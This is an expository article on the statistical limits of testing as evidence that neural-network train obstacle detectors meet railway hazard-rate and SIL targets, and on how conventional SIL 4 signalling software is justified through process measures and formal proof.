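# The limits of testing as proof that learned train obstacle detectors meet railway hazard rates

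## Train obstacle detection and the railway hazard-rate targets

Train obstacle detection means noticing people, vehicles, fallen trees and other objects on the track ahead early enough to sound the horn or stop. On most railways the driver does this by eye. Operators who want to run trains without a driver on open lines need a machine to do it, and the leading candidates are learned detectors. These are programs, usually neural networks fed by cameras or laser scanners, that are trained on data instead of following rules written by an engineer. European railway safety rules limit how often a safety function may fail dangerously, and for the most serious consequences the limit is once in a billion operating hours. It is far from clear that any practicable amount of testing could show that a learned detector meets such a limit.

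### The driver's lookout

Signalling keeps trains away from one another. An interlocking, the logic that controls points and signals, lets a train into a section of line only when no other train occupies it, and train protection equipment brakes a train that runs past its permitted limit. None of this equipment detects a boulder or a child on the rails. The railway relies on the driver to watch for such obstacles, sound the horn and brake. Tagiew and Balaji (2025) report in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* that about 69% of a driver's tasks depend on sight, and they rank errors in watching the track as having the most serious effects.

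At line speed, a driver often sees an obstacle too late to stop the train. A train that decelerates at 1 m/s² needs almost a kilometre to stop from 160 km/h, about 390 m from 100 km/h and about 60 m from 40 km/h, excluding reaction time. In German field experiments that Tagiew and Balaji collect, drivers noticed a person at 240 m by day and at less than 60 m by night. In Japanese accident records, they noticed fallen rocks at a median distance of 30 m. When the train cannot stop in time, braking still reduces the speed of impact, and the horn can warn a person to step aside. Tagiew and Balaji also cite accident data from one European region, where drivers avoided about 28% of collisions in good visibility (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%) and only about 12% across all conditions.

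Engineers sort automatic train operation into grades. At grade 1, a driver controls the train under the supervision of protection equipment. At grade 2, a computer accelerates and brakes while a driver in front watches the line. At grade 3, there is no driver, but an attendant stays on board. At grade of automation 4 (GoA 4), no staff travel on the train. From grade 3 upwards, the railway has to replace the human lookout or make it unnecessary.

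Metros have mostly not needed obstacle detection to run without drivers. *Aufprall- und Überfahrerkennung im automatisierten Schienenverkehr* (Winkler-Höhn, Lauer, Laporte and colleagues, 2025), an article on detecting impacts and run-over objects, cites a 2021 count of more than 80 metro lines in 48 cities with GoA 4 equipment. These lines run on closed tracks, and many have platform screen doors, so operators can treat the track as free of foreign objects. An open main line has level crossings, wooded embankments and long stretches that anyone can walk onto, and closing all of it off would be too expensive.

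Winkler-Höhn and colleagues found only one GoA 4 operation on main lines in late 2025, run by the mining company Rio Tinto in Australia. The Danish State Railways has ordered 226 GoA 4 trains for Copenhagen's open S-Bane network and aims for fully driverless operation there in 2033, according to RailwayNews' *Siemens, Stadler Confirm €3B Copenhagen S-Bane GoA4 Train Deal* (2026). In Germany, Siemens, Deutsche Bahn and their partners demonstrated a train in September 2026 that drives itself from depot to station and brakes for obstacles. It travels at no more than 40 km/h, according to Boursorama's *En crise, le rail allemand veut se rajeunir à l'aide de l'IA*, and still needs approval, according to Siemens' *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel*.

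The limits on the German train are an example of an operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions of line, weather, speed and traffic in which a system may run. The idea recurs in all such projects. A slow run from a depot is a narrow domain that makes detection much easier, because a train that can stop within 60 m does not need to recognise anything at 800 m. However, any safety claim holds only inside the domain. *safe.trAIn* (Zeller, 2025), a talk on the German research project of that name for driverless regional trains, puts the ODD at the centre of development. The project also worked on monitors that flag objects outside the ODD definition, and in its examples one flagged a shopping trolley and a signal box.

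### From sensor data to "obstacle" or "clear"

An obstacle detector can work without machine learning by comparing laser measurements with a digital map and stopping the train for anything solid that the map does not contain. Telling kinds of object apart in open country is a different problem, however, and Zeller, Waschulzik, Schmid and colleagues (2023) say in *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* that traditional automation alone is not enough to replace the driver.

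In outline, a learned detector processes images from a camera or point clouds from a lidar, a scanner that measures distance with laser light. Each image or scan is called a frame. The software treats the frame as a long list of numbers and passes it through the layers of a neural network. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored weights, adds them up and passes the result to the next layer. The last layer produces a score, for example between 0 and 1, for the presence of an obstacle. If the score reaches the developers' threshold, the output is "obstacle", and otherwise it is "clear". Developers train the network with examples rather than writing down what a person looks like. They supply a great many frames on which people have marked the obstacles, and an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights until the scores agree with the marks.

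A railway system must also determine whether an object is in the train's path, because a person on a platform two metres from the train is not an obstacle but a person between the rails 300 m ahead is. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, name this link between object and track, along with distance, as the reasons why results from road vehicles do not carry over directly. An object 90 cm wide at 800 m looks about an eighth as wide as the full Moon. In the design that Zeller presents, one component finds the track, another locates the train, and several detectors, at least one of them not learned, search for objects. Fusion software combines their outputs, and a last stage determines whether something lies in the path.

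A detector can fail in two ways. A miss is an obstacle that the detector reports too late or not at all. A report at 50 m, for example, is of little use to a train travelling at 160 km/h. A false alarm is a report of an obstacle where there is none. Misses are dangerous, while false alarms mostly cost money and cause frustration, but false alarms can also do harm. Gabler and Hiremath, two engineers writing for the Australian consultancy Acmena, point out that a heavy freight train that stops on a long, steep grade may be unable to restart, and that a viaduct or a tunnel is a bad place to strand passengers.

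Lowering a detector's threshold reduces misses but causes more false alarms. Almost every frame that a train records shows a clear track, so even a very low false-alarm rate per frame can cause frequent stops. Suppose a detector processes ten frames a second and raises a false alarm once in a million frames, and each false alarm stops the train. Each train would then make a needless stop about every 28 hours of operation. A fleet of 1,000 trains that each run 5,000 hours a year would make about 180,000 such stops a year. Designers therefore cannot lower the threshold far enough to eliminate misses, so a railway needs to know what rate of misses it may accept.

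### From a hazard to a safety integrity level

In railways, a hazard is a condition that can lead to an accident. For obstacle detection, Gleirscher and colleagues define the hazard as the detector signalling "no obstacle" when an obstacle is present. The tolerable hazard rate (THR) is the highest acceptable rate of a given hazard per operating hour. Railways and authorities derive it from accident history, regulation and established practice.

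A hazard usually has several possible causes, which engineers set out in a diagram called a fault tree. They then divide the THR among the functions involved. The share allotted to the dangerous failures of one function is its tolerable functional failure rate (TFFR). Gabler and Hiremath of Acmena give the example of a signalling system that fails to detect a train, a hazard for which they set the THR at 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. The system has 70 units: 8 interlockings or similar controllers, 60 axle counters (devices that count wheels into and out of a section), one power supply and one communication system. They assume that a failure in any one unit is enough to cause the hazard, so the failure rates add up. An equal split gives each unit a limit of 5 × 10⁻⁸ / 70, or about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is 70 times stricter than the THR and equivalent to one dangerous failure in 1.4 billion hours.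 An obstacle detector would likewise have to share the THR for collisions with whatever else could cause them, such as a faulty map or a brake command that never arrives.

The TFFR then determines which of the four safety integrity levels (SILs) in EN 50129, the European standard for safety-related electronic signalling systems, applies. The last column below shows what each TFFR band would mean for the fleet running 5 million train-hours a year, with one such function on every train.

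| Level | TFFR per hour | Dangerous failures a year in the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ | 0.005 to 0.05 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | 0.05 to 0.5 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 0.5 to 5 |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 5 to 50 |

At the strict end of SIL 4, the whole fleet would have one dangerous failure in 200 years. Each SIL also requires measures for specification, design, review and testing in addition to its band of failure rates, and these measures get stricter as the level rises. A supplier who has computed a low enough failure rate without following them has not achieved the level.

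European Union law also sets numerical targets. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1136* (2015) amended the common safety method, Regulation 402/2013, which governs how companies show that the risk of a railway system is acceptable. They may follow a recognised code of practice, compare the system with a similar one already in use, or estimate the risk explicitly. Two design targets apply to explicit estimates. If a failure could credibly lead directly to a catastrophic accident, which typically affects a large number of people and causes multiple fatalities, the target is at most 10⁻⁹ failures per operating hour. If it could lead directly to a critical accident, which typically affects very few people and causes at least one death, the target is at most 10⁻⁷. A company that demonstrates the required rate need not reduce the risk further. It may use a weaker target if it can show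 that other barriers, or the existing level of safety, make up the difference.

It is not obvious which target fits an obstacle detector. Zeller separates the aim of protecting people on the track from that of protecting passengers from collisions with heavy objects such as trucks or landslides. Under the Commission's definitions, striking one walker is a critical accident, and derailing a full train on a landslide is probably a catastrophic one. The same function could therefore fall under 10⁻⁷ for the walker and 10⁻⁹ for the landslide. The word "directly", which means that no additional failure has to occur, is also open to interpretation. A missed detection does harm only when something is on the track, but it is unclear whether a tree brought down by a storm counts as an additional failure.

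### Random and systematic failures

The hourly rates were originally developed for hardware. Nobody can predict when a particular relay or capacitor will wear out, but large numbers of them fail at a steady rate, which engineers can look up in handbooks and combine in a fault tree. These are random failures. The European Commission defines a systematic failure as one that occurs repeatedly under some particular combination of inputs or conditions. A programming mistake is the usual example, because the software fails whenever the triggering inputs return, even if the computer is replaced with an identical one. Railways control such faults through the quality of the development process, and the common safety method requires this control as well as the numerical target.

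Safety engineers disagree on whether a neural network's errors count as systematic or random. The errors seem to fit the definition of systematic, because a trained network with fixed weights gives the same wrong answer to the same frame every time. But the frames themselves arrive more or less by chance, as people, weather and light combine in front of the train, so misses across a fleet would have some frequency. Gleirscher and colleagues combine the two views. They call the errors systematic misclassifications, use statistical tests to estimate their residual probability, and carry that probability into a hazard rate per hour. Gabler and Hiremath of Acmena would keep the hourly rates for the hardware and the SIL measures for the conventional software around the network, and give the network a separate performance figure that engineers measure and keep monitoring in service.

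Anyone who classes the detector's errors as systematic and relies on process must explain what a sound process for training a network is. Zeller notes that no standard contains a generally accepted method by which a learned component can fulfil a SIL. Assigning the errors a rate instead requires statistical evidence, and the lower the rate, the more evidence is needed.

### The spread of targets

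The targets for the detector therefore differ widely. If the landslide case is decisive, the European rules lead to 10⁻⁹ per hour, at the strict end of SIL 4. Gleirscher and colleagues, who consider freight trains at up to 120 km/h, use 10⁻⁷ per hour, at the lenient end of SIL 3. Zeller gives the safe.trAIn project's target as a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of about 1%, or one miss per hundred obstacles that the detector should report, rather than as an hourly rate. Comparing that figure with the other two requires knowing how often trains meet obstacles. The target also largely determines what testing can contribute. A test team can learn something about a claim of 1% by staging a few hundred obstacles, but a claim of 10⁻⁹ per hour requires far more evidence.

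## How much failure-free operation a hazard rate demands

The most direct evidence for a low rate of dangerous failures is a long period of operation without one. The longer the period, the lower the rate a railway can reasonably claim, though no period proves that the rate is zero. A short calculation gives the number of failure-free hours needed for any target rate.

### The zero-failure bound

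If dangerous failures occur independently and at a constant average rate of λ per hour, they follow a Poisson process. A test of T hours can be divided into n short, equal intervals. The probability of a failure in any one interval is about λT/n, so the probability of no failure in the whole test is about (1 − λT/n)ⁿ. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches e^(−λT), where e is about 2.718. For example, a detector that fails dangerously once per million hours on average has a 37% chance of running for a million hours without a dangerous failure. A million failure-free hours is therefore fairly weak evidence that the rate is below one per million hours.

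Now let λ₀ be the target rate. A detector whose true rate is λ₀ or higher gets through T hours without a failure with a probability of at most e^(−λ₀T). The testers choose T to make this probability small. For a confidence level C they set e^(−λ₀T) equal to 1 − C, which gives

T = −ln(1 − C) / λ₀

where ln is the natural logarithm. At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is 2.996, so the test takes about 3/λ₀ hours. The table applies this to three railway targets and to the example fleet of 1,000 trains that each run 5,000 hours a year.

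| Target per hour | Failure-free hours at 95% confidence | Years of the example fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁷ | 6 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁸ | 60 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁹ | 600 |

To finish the 10⁻⁹ test in five years, a railway would have to run 120,000 trains. Copenhagen's S-Bane has 226 driverless trains on order. At 5,000 hours a year each, they would take more than 26 years to support even a claim of 10⁻⁷.

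A lower confidence level shortens the test, but not by enough. At 50% confidence the factor falls from 3 to 0.69, and the example fleet would still need about 139 years to demonstrate a hazard rate of 10⁻⁹. A detector that only just misses the target would then pass about half the time. At 95% confidence, at most one in twenty detectors that miss the target would pass. The probability that a detector that has passed meets the target need not be 95%, because it also depends on how plausible the claim was before the test.

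### Failures during the test

Testers can allow for a small number of dangerous failures by running the test for longer. If they allow one, they find the test length by setting the probability of at most one failure to 0.05. Writing m for λ₀T, they solve e^(−m)(1 + m) = 0.05 and get m = 4.74. If they allow two, they solve e^(−m)(1 + m + m²/2) = 0.05 and get m = 6.30. The last two columns below give the chance that a detector passes if its true rate is half or a tenth of the target.

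| Failures allowed | Length of test | Example fleet, for 10⁻⁹ per hour | Chance of passing at half the target rate | Chance of passing at a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/λ₀ | 600 years | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4.74/λ₀ | 950 years | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 6.30/λ₀ | 1,260 years | 39% | 97% |

The testers have to choose the row before they start. Suppose they plan for no failures, see one failure, and extend the test from 3.00/λ₀ to 4.74/λ₀. A detector exactly at the target rate then has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to about 7.6%.

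The zero-failure test is the shortest, but it often rejects detectors that meet the target. A detector with half the permitted failure rate will still fail the test 78% of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, a detector would need a failure rate almost 60 times lower than the target. A supplier confident that its detector has half the permitted failure rate would need a test of about 19/λ₀ hours, with up to twelve failures allowed, for an 80% chance of showing that it meets the target. For a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the example fleet would take almost 3,900 years to complete that test. The 3/λ₀ rule therefore gives the least operation that could support a claim, and a supplier should expect to need more.

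### The argument that testing cannot reach such rates

Engineers faced this problem decades ago, when computers took over aircraft controls. Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli (1993), argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no statistical method could confirm the failure rates that aviation demanded. They treated software failures as random because the inputs arrive by chance, as do those who assign a rate to a neural network's errors. If each input causes a failure with a small constant probability p, and the software receives K inputs an hour, the probability of a failure within t hours is about 1 − e^(−Kpt), which is the Poisson model again.

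Butler and Finelli take as their example a system that may fail with a probability of 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour flight, which corresponds to one failure in 10¹⁰ hours. One copy of the system would take 1.14 million years on average to fail once, and 10,000 copies would take 114 years to produce a single failure. One failure is also too few to judge by. Butler and Finelli therefore design a test to separate a good system, with one failure in 10¹⁰ hours, from a bad one, with one failure in 10⁹ hours. They accept a 5% risk of rejecting the good system and a 1% risk of accepting the bad one. The test runs until the third failure, which takes 10,000 copies of the good system 342 years on average. That figure somewhat overstates the difficulty. The testers could accept the system once the copies had run for a total of 8.2 × 10⁹ hours, or 93 years, with fewer than three failures, because later failures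 would not change the verdict. No aircraft maker can wait 93 years either, and Butler and Finelli point out that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten copies on test.

Butler and Finelli examined whether developers could extrapolate from the improvement they usually make by repairing software when it fails, instead of testing the final version at length. They used data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. At ten inputs a second, the flight requirement is 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the trend continued perfectly, the developers would have to find and repair 23 faults to meet it, and finding the last one alone would take 340,000 years. For the other five programs, that time ranges from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

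By their calculations, testing is more practical for systems that rarely receive inputs. If testing one input takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from 1.14 million years for a system with ten inputs a second to 32 years for one with an input an hour, and to 1.3 years for one with an input a day. Flight controls don't benefit, because they need a continuous stream of inputs. A train obstacle detector is harder to classify, because it processes many frames a second but rarely meets an obstacle. Its expected test time therefore depends heavily on whether the testers count hours, frames or encounters.

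Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach the same conclusion using Bayesian reasoning, which updates a prior belief about the failure rate with evidence. For an observer who starts with no information, they derive that after t₀ failure-free hours, the probability of surviving another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). The observer can therefore give the system an even chance of running for as long again as it already has. To give it an even chance of surviving the next 10⁹ hours, the observer must first see 10⁹ failure-free hours. After 3 × 10⁹ such hours, the probability of surviving another 10⁹ rises to three in four.

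The difficulty arises in both classical and Bayesian statistics. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) report that the two approaches generally give results within a factor of ten of each other, unless the observer starts with very strong prior beliefs. Such beliefs can shorten the test, and *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) later proposed basing them on confidence that the software contains no faults at all. But the conclusion then depends mostly on the beliefs rather than on the test. In the 1993 paper's example, an observer who wants an even chance of a million hours without failure, but will test for only a thousand, must essentially have believed in the million hours from the start.

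Littlewood and Strigini also explain why repairs bring diminishing returns. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early, and fixing them improves the software a great deal. The remaining faults are harder to find, and fixing each one helps less. In one command and control system, total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to failure after 40 failures, and 70 times after 130. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of execution. A railway that relies on testing and repair to reach 10⁻⁹ should therefore expect progress to slow as it gets closer.

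A society may sensibly want a hazard rate that it has no way to confirm by observation before the system enters service. By Littlewood and Strigini's account, a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour gives a fleet of 1,000 aircraft about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, which is a reasonable demand for one of many critical systems on board. At that rate, the example fleet of trains would have about a 14% chance over the same period. Littlewood and Strigini also mention a stricter limit of 10⁻¹² per hour for a safety-critical processor for urban trains. Under the 3/λ₀ rule, the example fleet would need 600,000 years of failure-free operation to demonstrate it.

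### The counterpart for road vehicles

The argument returned with self-driving cars, when Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, how far such cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Using the zero-failure calculation with miles in place of hours, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

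Kalra and Paddock then drop the assumption of perfect performance. To estimate a death rate near the human one to within 20%, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. If the cars are in fact 20% better than human drivers, the fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles, over about 500 years, to have an 80% chance of showing with 95% confidence that they are better. For a railway detector, estimating a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour to within 20% also takes about 96 dangerous failures, and the example fleet would need some 190 years to produce them.

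At 25 miles per hour, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. The strict end of SIL 4 is roughly 270 times lower, so the road vehicle rate is easier to demonstrate through failure-free operation.

Car makers can also study more frequent events, such as crashes. Kalra and Paddock calculate that 1.6 million miles without a crash, or about a month with the same fleet, would match the human rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Bishop (2016) argued that crashes might be the better measure anyway, because driverless cars will still have seat belts and airbags, which do much to prevent a crash from becoming fatal. From the report's graph, he estimated that the test would take about a million miles, or 100 cars driving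 10,000 miles each in a year. His approach works if crashes of driverless cars are about as deadly as other crashes, which a test of that size could not establish.

A railway gains less from counting frequent precursors instead of rare accidents, because its target is already set for dangerous failures of the function rather than for deaths. It could also count milder events, such as obstacles that the detector reports late but still in time. It would then have to know how many late reports there are for every miss, and it cannot measure that ratio without observing misses.

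### Hours for a "proven in use" claim

Under safety standards, a supplier can also argue that a component is "proven in use" because it has run long enough in service without a dangerous failure. Braband of Siemens Mobility and Schäbe of the inspection company TÜV Rheinland consider this argument for learned systems in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). They cite a minimum of 3 × 10⁶ failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 3 × 10⁸ for SIL 4, and add that such totals are hard to accumulate in practice. They conclude that assessors have to analyse the trained model itself.

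The SIL 4 figure comes from applying the 3/λ₀ rule to a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, the lenient end of the SIL 4 band. The example fleet would take 60 years to run that many hours. A claim at the strict end would need ten times as many hours.

The SIL 1 figure that Braband and Schäbe cite, 3 × 10⁶ hours, does not follow the same rule. The relevant guidance, Annex D in part 7 of IEC 61508, the general international standard for the safety of electronic control systems, gives initial guidelines for judging existing software by its operating experience, as quoted by Ladkin (2016) in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*. Under IEC 61508, a continuously operating SIL 1 function may have at most one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, according to the chapter *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*. Three times that period is 3 × 10⁵ hours, a tenth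 of the cited figure, which would fit the lenient end of SIL 2.

It would also fit the strict end of SIL 1. Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use*, a chip maker's blog post, mentions an argument for working from the strict end, that a single component should use only a tenth of the whole safety function's failure budget. But on that reading SIL 4 would need 3 × 10⁹ hours, so neither reading explains both figures. The discrepancy matters little for the example fleet, which would collect 3 × 10⁵ hours in about three weeks and 3 × 10⁶ in about seven months.

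On these numbers alone, a large fleet could support a SIL 2 claim within a year. But according to *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, a post to the same mailing list, most engineers who discussed the rules for IEC 61508 thought it implausible that companies would have enough data of the required quality even for SIL 2. Braband and Schäbe stress that the hours count only if the copies of the product are similar and work in similar environments. Somebody must also have kept reliable records of failures. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that part 3 of IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating SIL 4 software, even though part 7 says such techniques can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

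### What the bound assumes

The 3/λ₀ rule assumes that the failure rate is constant, failures are independent, the test resembles later service, the detector does not change, and somebody notices every failure. Most violations of these assumptions make the bound too low, so the true failure rate may exceed it.

If the hazard rate varies during the test, for example because the detector misses more obstacles at night, the bound still applies to the average rate, provided that nights make up the same share of the test as of later service. The average can still hide a higher rate on one train with a badly aligned camera. A rate that rises after the test is a more serious problem, because it makes the bound too optimistic. The rate can rise as lenses age, trees grow into the view, and people start to use vehicles that did not exist when the developers collected the training data. If conditions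 become easier instead, the bound is too pessimistic. Butler and Finelli note that measuring a changing rate would take even more testing than measuring a constant one.

Failures often come in clusters. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes several causes. A system may enter a region of inputs that it handles badly and stay there for a while, a first failure may corrupt its internal state, or its surroundings may become steadily more difficult. Trains on the same network also share the weather. Suppose that a rare combination of snow and low sun occurs once in 20 years on average, and that the fleet then misses 20 obstacles in a few days. This averages one miss a year, or 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is twice a target of 10⁻⁷. If the misses were independent, the fleet would have only a 0.25% chance of completing the six-year test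 without a miss. With the misses clustered, it has a 74% chance, because the bad weather will probably not occur during those six years. Running a thousand trains instead of one multiplies the operating hours by a thousand but does not add any winters to the test. The bound would be too pessimistic if failures were spaced more evenly than chance, but it is hard to see what would cause this in a detector.

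Unrepresentative testing can greatly distort the measured hazard rate. Suppose that darkness and fog make up 20% of service hours and account for 90% of the misses. A test in clear daylight would then measure only an eighth of the true average rate, and the claimed bound would be too low by the same factor. A test on unusually difficult lines would err in the safe direction, but the railway could not say by how much. Littlewood and Strigini warn that the same program can be far more reliable for one user than for another, and that nobody knows how to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another. A railway that extends a detector's operational design domain therefore has no sound way to carry over all the hours from the old domain.

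The hours also count only for the version of the detector that ran them. Retraining the network changes many of its weights, and it may start to miss obstacles it used to report. Adding up hours across versions is too pessimistic if the new version is better and too optimistic if it is worse. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to the harm a bad repair can do, and that the only way to gain confidence in a repair seems to be another long run without failure. This conflicts with the usual practice of improving a network as new data arrive. If the example fleet received a new version every year, each version would collect 5 million hours. Even with no dangerous failures, that supports a claim of only 6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, in the SIL 2 band.

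Finally, a failure that nobody notices counts as failure-free operation. If the railway learns of only one miss in ten, a test without recorded failures limits only the rate of noticed misses, and the limit on all misses is ten times higher. To support the original claim, the fleet would have to run ten times as long, or 6,000 years instead of 600 for a target of 10⁻⁹. Unnoticed misses always make the bound too optimistic, and they are a real danger for obstacle detection because a miss may go unrecorded when the person steps off the track in time.

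## How conventional SIL 4 signalling software is justified

Railways already run interlockings and train protection computers at SIL 4, although no supplier tested them for 3 × 10⁹ hours first. Suppliers calculate a failure rate for the hardware but assign none to the software. For the software, they present evidence that they specified, wrote and checked it in a prescribed way, and an independent assessor reviews that evidence.

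### The safety case and the hardware rate

Under EN 50129, a supplier sets out its argument in a safety case, which defines the system, describes how quality and safety were managed, and presents the technical evidence. The technical part contains the hardware calculation, in which a fault tree combines the components' dangerous failure rates.

Ordinary electronics falls far short of SIL 4 by itself. A computer board might fail once in 100,000 hours, or 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is 10,000 times too often for the strict end of the band. Designers can run two boards side by side, compare their outputs, and switch to a safe state if they differ. Suppose the comparison reveals a failed board within an hour. The first failure in a pair occurs at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, and the other board has a probability of about 10⁻⁵ of failing within the next hour. Double failures therefore occur at about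 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, and only those in which both boards produce the same wrong output are dangerous. Engineers can support this figure without a billion hours of testing because they calculate it from the failure rate of a single board, which they can measure. By the 3/λ₀ rule, 35 boards running for a year without a failure would support a claim of 10⁻⁵ per hour.

The calculation also needs a safe state, which signalling has. If an interlocking sets all its signals to red, the trains stop. Engineers design the equipment so that most faults lead to a safe state. For example, an axle counter that loses its count reports its section as occupied.

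However, two boards that run the same program do not fail independently, because a programming mistake gives both the same wrong output and the comparison finds no difference. CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), the European software standard EN 50716, classes every software fault as systematic. The fault tree in effect gives the software a failure rate of zero and relies on the development measures to make that assumption reasonable.

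### Required measures for the software

Suppliers long followed EN 50128 for these measures. EN 50716 has replaced it, and national bodies have until 30 October 2026 to withdraw conflicting standards. EN 50716 has five levels of software integrity, from Basic Integrity to SIL 4. For each level, its tables rank techniques as mandatory, highly recommended, recommended or not recommended. A supplier that omits a highly recommended technique must record its reasons, unless it uses a combination of techniques that the tables approve.

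At SIL 3 and SIL 4, the mandatory items include a modular design, coding standards, fully defined interfaces and traceability, which means that the supplier can follow each requirement through the design and the code to the tests that check it. Testers must also measure how much of the code their tests exercised. One accepted way is to show that the tests took every branch and covered the conditions that decide between branches.

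Other rules govern who may do each job. Whoever designs or programs a component may not test it or act as verifier or validator, the two roles that check the work. The validator decides whether to agree to the software's release, and at SIL 3 and SIL 4 does not report to the project manager. From SIL 1 upwards, an assessor from outside the project team must also judge whether the software is fit for its intended use. The assessor may work for the supplier but must be organisationally independent of everyone on the project.

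CENELEC highly recommends formal proof, a mathematical demonstration that a program meets its specification, at SIL 3 and SIL 4. However, one approved combination of techniques replaces it with static analysis, which examines the code without running it, so a supplier can reach SIL 4 without a mathematical proof. CENELEC also concedes in the standard's introduction that there is no known way to prove that reasonably complex safety software is free of faults, especially faults in the specification.

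### The proofs for Paris metro line 14

Paris metro line 14, which opened in 1998 as the city's first driverless line, is the best-known case of a supplier using formal proof. The operator, RATP, had reason to want it after its experience with SACEM, an earlier computer-based protection system on the RER A suburban line. *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2017) reports that SACEM had more than 60,000 lines of application code. Its developers followed a rigorous process, but worries about the software arose before the system entered service, and RATP then had the finished code modelled in Z, a mathematical notation for specifications.

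For line 14, the supplier Matra Transport International used the B method to build proof into the development from the start. Engineers begin with an abstract model of what the software must achieve and replace it step by step with more concrete versions, a process called refinement. *Automated Property Verification for Large Scale B Models with ProB* describes how engineers at Siemens prove each refinement step correct and then use a code generator to translate the last version into the programming language Ada.

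A simplified example shows what such a proof covers. A function calculates how far a train may travel, which the specification defines as the farthest section boundary for which every section between it and the train is free. The program checks the sections in order and stops at the first occupied one. To prove it correct, engineers show that every section the program has passed is free at all times while it runs. This is true at the start, when the program has passed no sections, and it stays true because the program moves on only if the next section is free. When the program stops, it has reached either an occupied section or the end of the route, so the result meets the specification. With 40 sections ahead, there are about a trillion combinations of free and occupied sections, which is too many to test on the real equipment, but the proof covers them all.

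Each such statement that the engineers must prove is called a proof obligation. Software tools prove most of them, and people prove the rest interactively. *Scalability of Formal Methods* (Mentre, 2014), a mailing-list post about industrial use of B, reports that all obligations were proved, with skilled engineers handling 3.3% to 8.1% of them, or 1,400 to 2,200. These figures imply totals of roughly 27,000 to 42,000.

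The proofs for line 14 show that the safety-critical code conforms to the abstract model in B. They do not show that the model is right, because engineers wrote it from requirements in ordinary language. If the requirements in the example above had ignored the possibility of a train rolling backwards into a free section, the engineers would have proved that the code correctly implements an unsafe rule. People have to catch such mistakes through reviews, hazard analysis and tests. The proofs also assume that the computer executes the program correctly. To detect execution errors, Matra used a coded processor, which attaches a check code to each value so that a faulty calculation almost always produces an invalid code.

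### Process as evidence of a failure rate

Critics of this approach point out that following a process does not demonstrate any particular failure rate. The tables in EN 50716 support this criticism, because they require the same techniques for SIL 3 as for SIL 4, although the TFFR bands differ by a factor of ten. The techniques therefore cannot make SIL 4 software ten times more reliable than SIL 3 software. Similarly, Rushby and colleagues count 71 assurance objectives in DO-178C for the most critical class of aircraft software and 69 for the next class down.

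Rushby and colleagues explain the gap by what assurance examines. A failure happens when software runs, whereas most assurance consists of studying requirements, designs and code that are not running. By the time assessors look at the software, nobody expects them to find faults, and finding some would cast doubt on the whole development. In their view, the work instead supports a degree of confidence that the software has no dangerous faults at all. If p is the probability that the software is free of such faults, and q is the probability that faulty software fails on any one demand, the probability of surviving n demands is

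p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ

The first term does not shrink as n grows. If assessors can justify p = 0.99, the software has at least a 99% chance of never failing dangerously, however long it runs. This gives the development process a logical role in the safety argument, but somebody still has to justify the 0.99. Rushby and colleagues proposed experiments that would ask certifiers how many of 100 approved systems they would expect ever to fail, and count the systems in service that never had, but they did not report results.

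Suppliers can cite service records. *Automated Property Verification for Large Scale B Models with ProB* quotes a statement that line 14 had not had a single malfunction since it opened. CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) makes a similar claim after more than 25 years, although CLEARSY sells the software tool for the B method. Even with no malfunctions, 50 trains each running 5,000 hours a year for 25 years would accumulate 6.25 million train-hours, which by the 3/λ₀ rule supports a claim of only about 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, in the SIL 2 band. Interlockings can accumulate more hours because they run day and night. A design with 1,000 installations would reach 3 × 10⁸ hours in about 34 years, enough for the lenient end of SIL 4 if the software hardly changed in that time.

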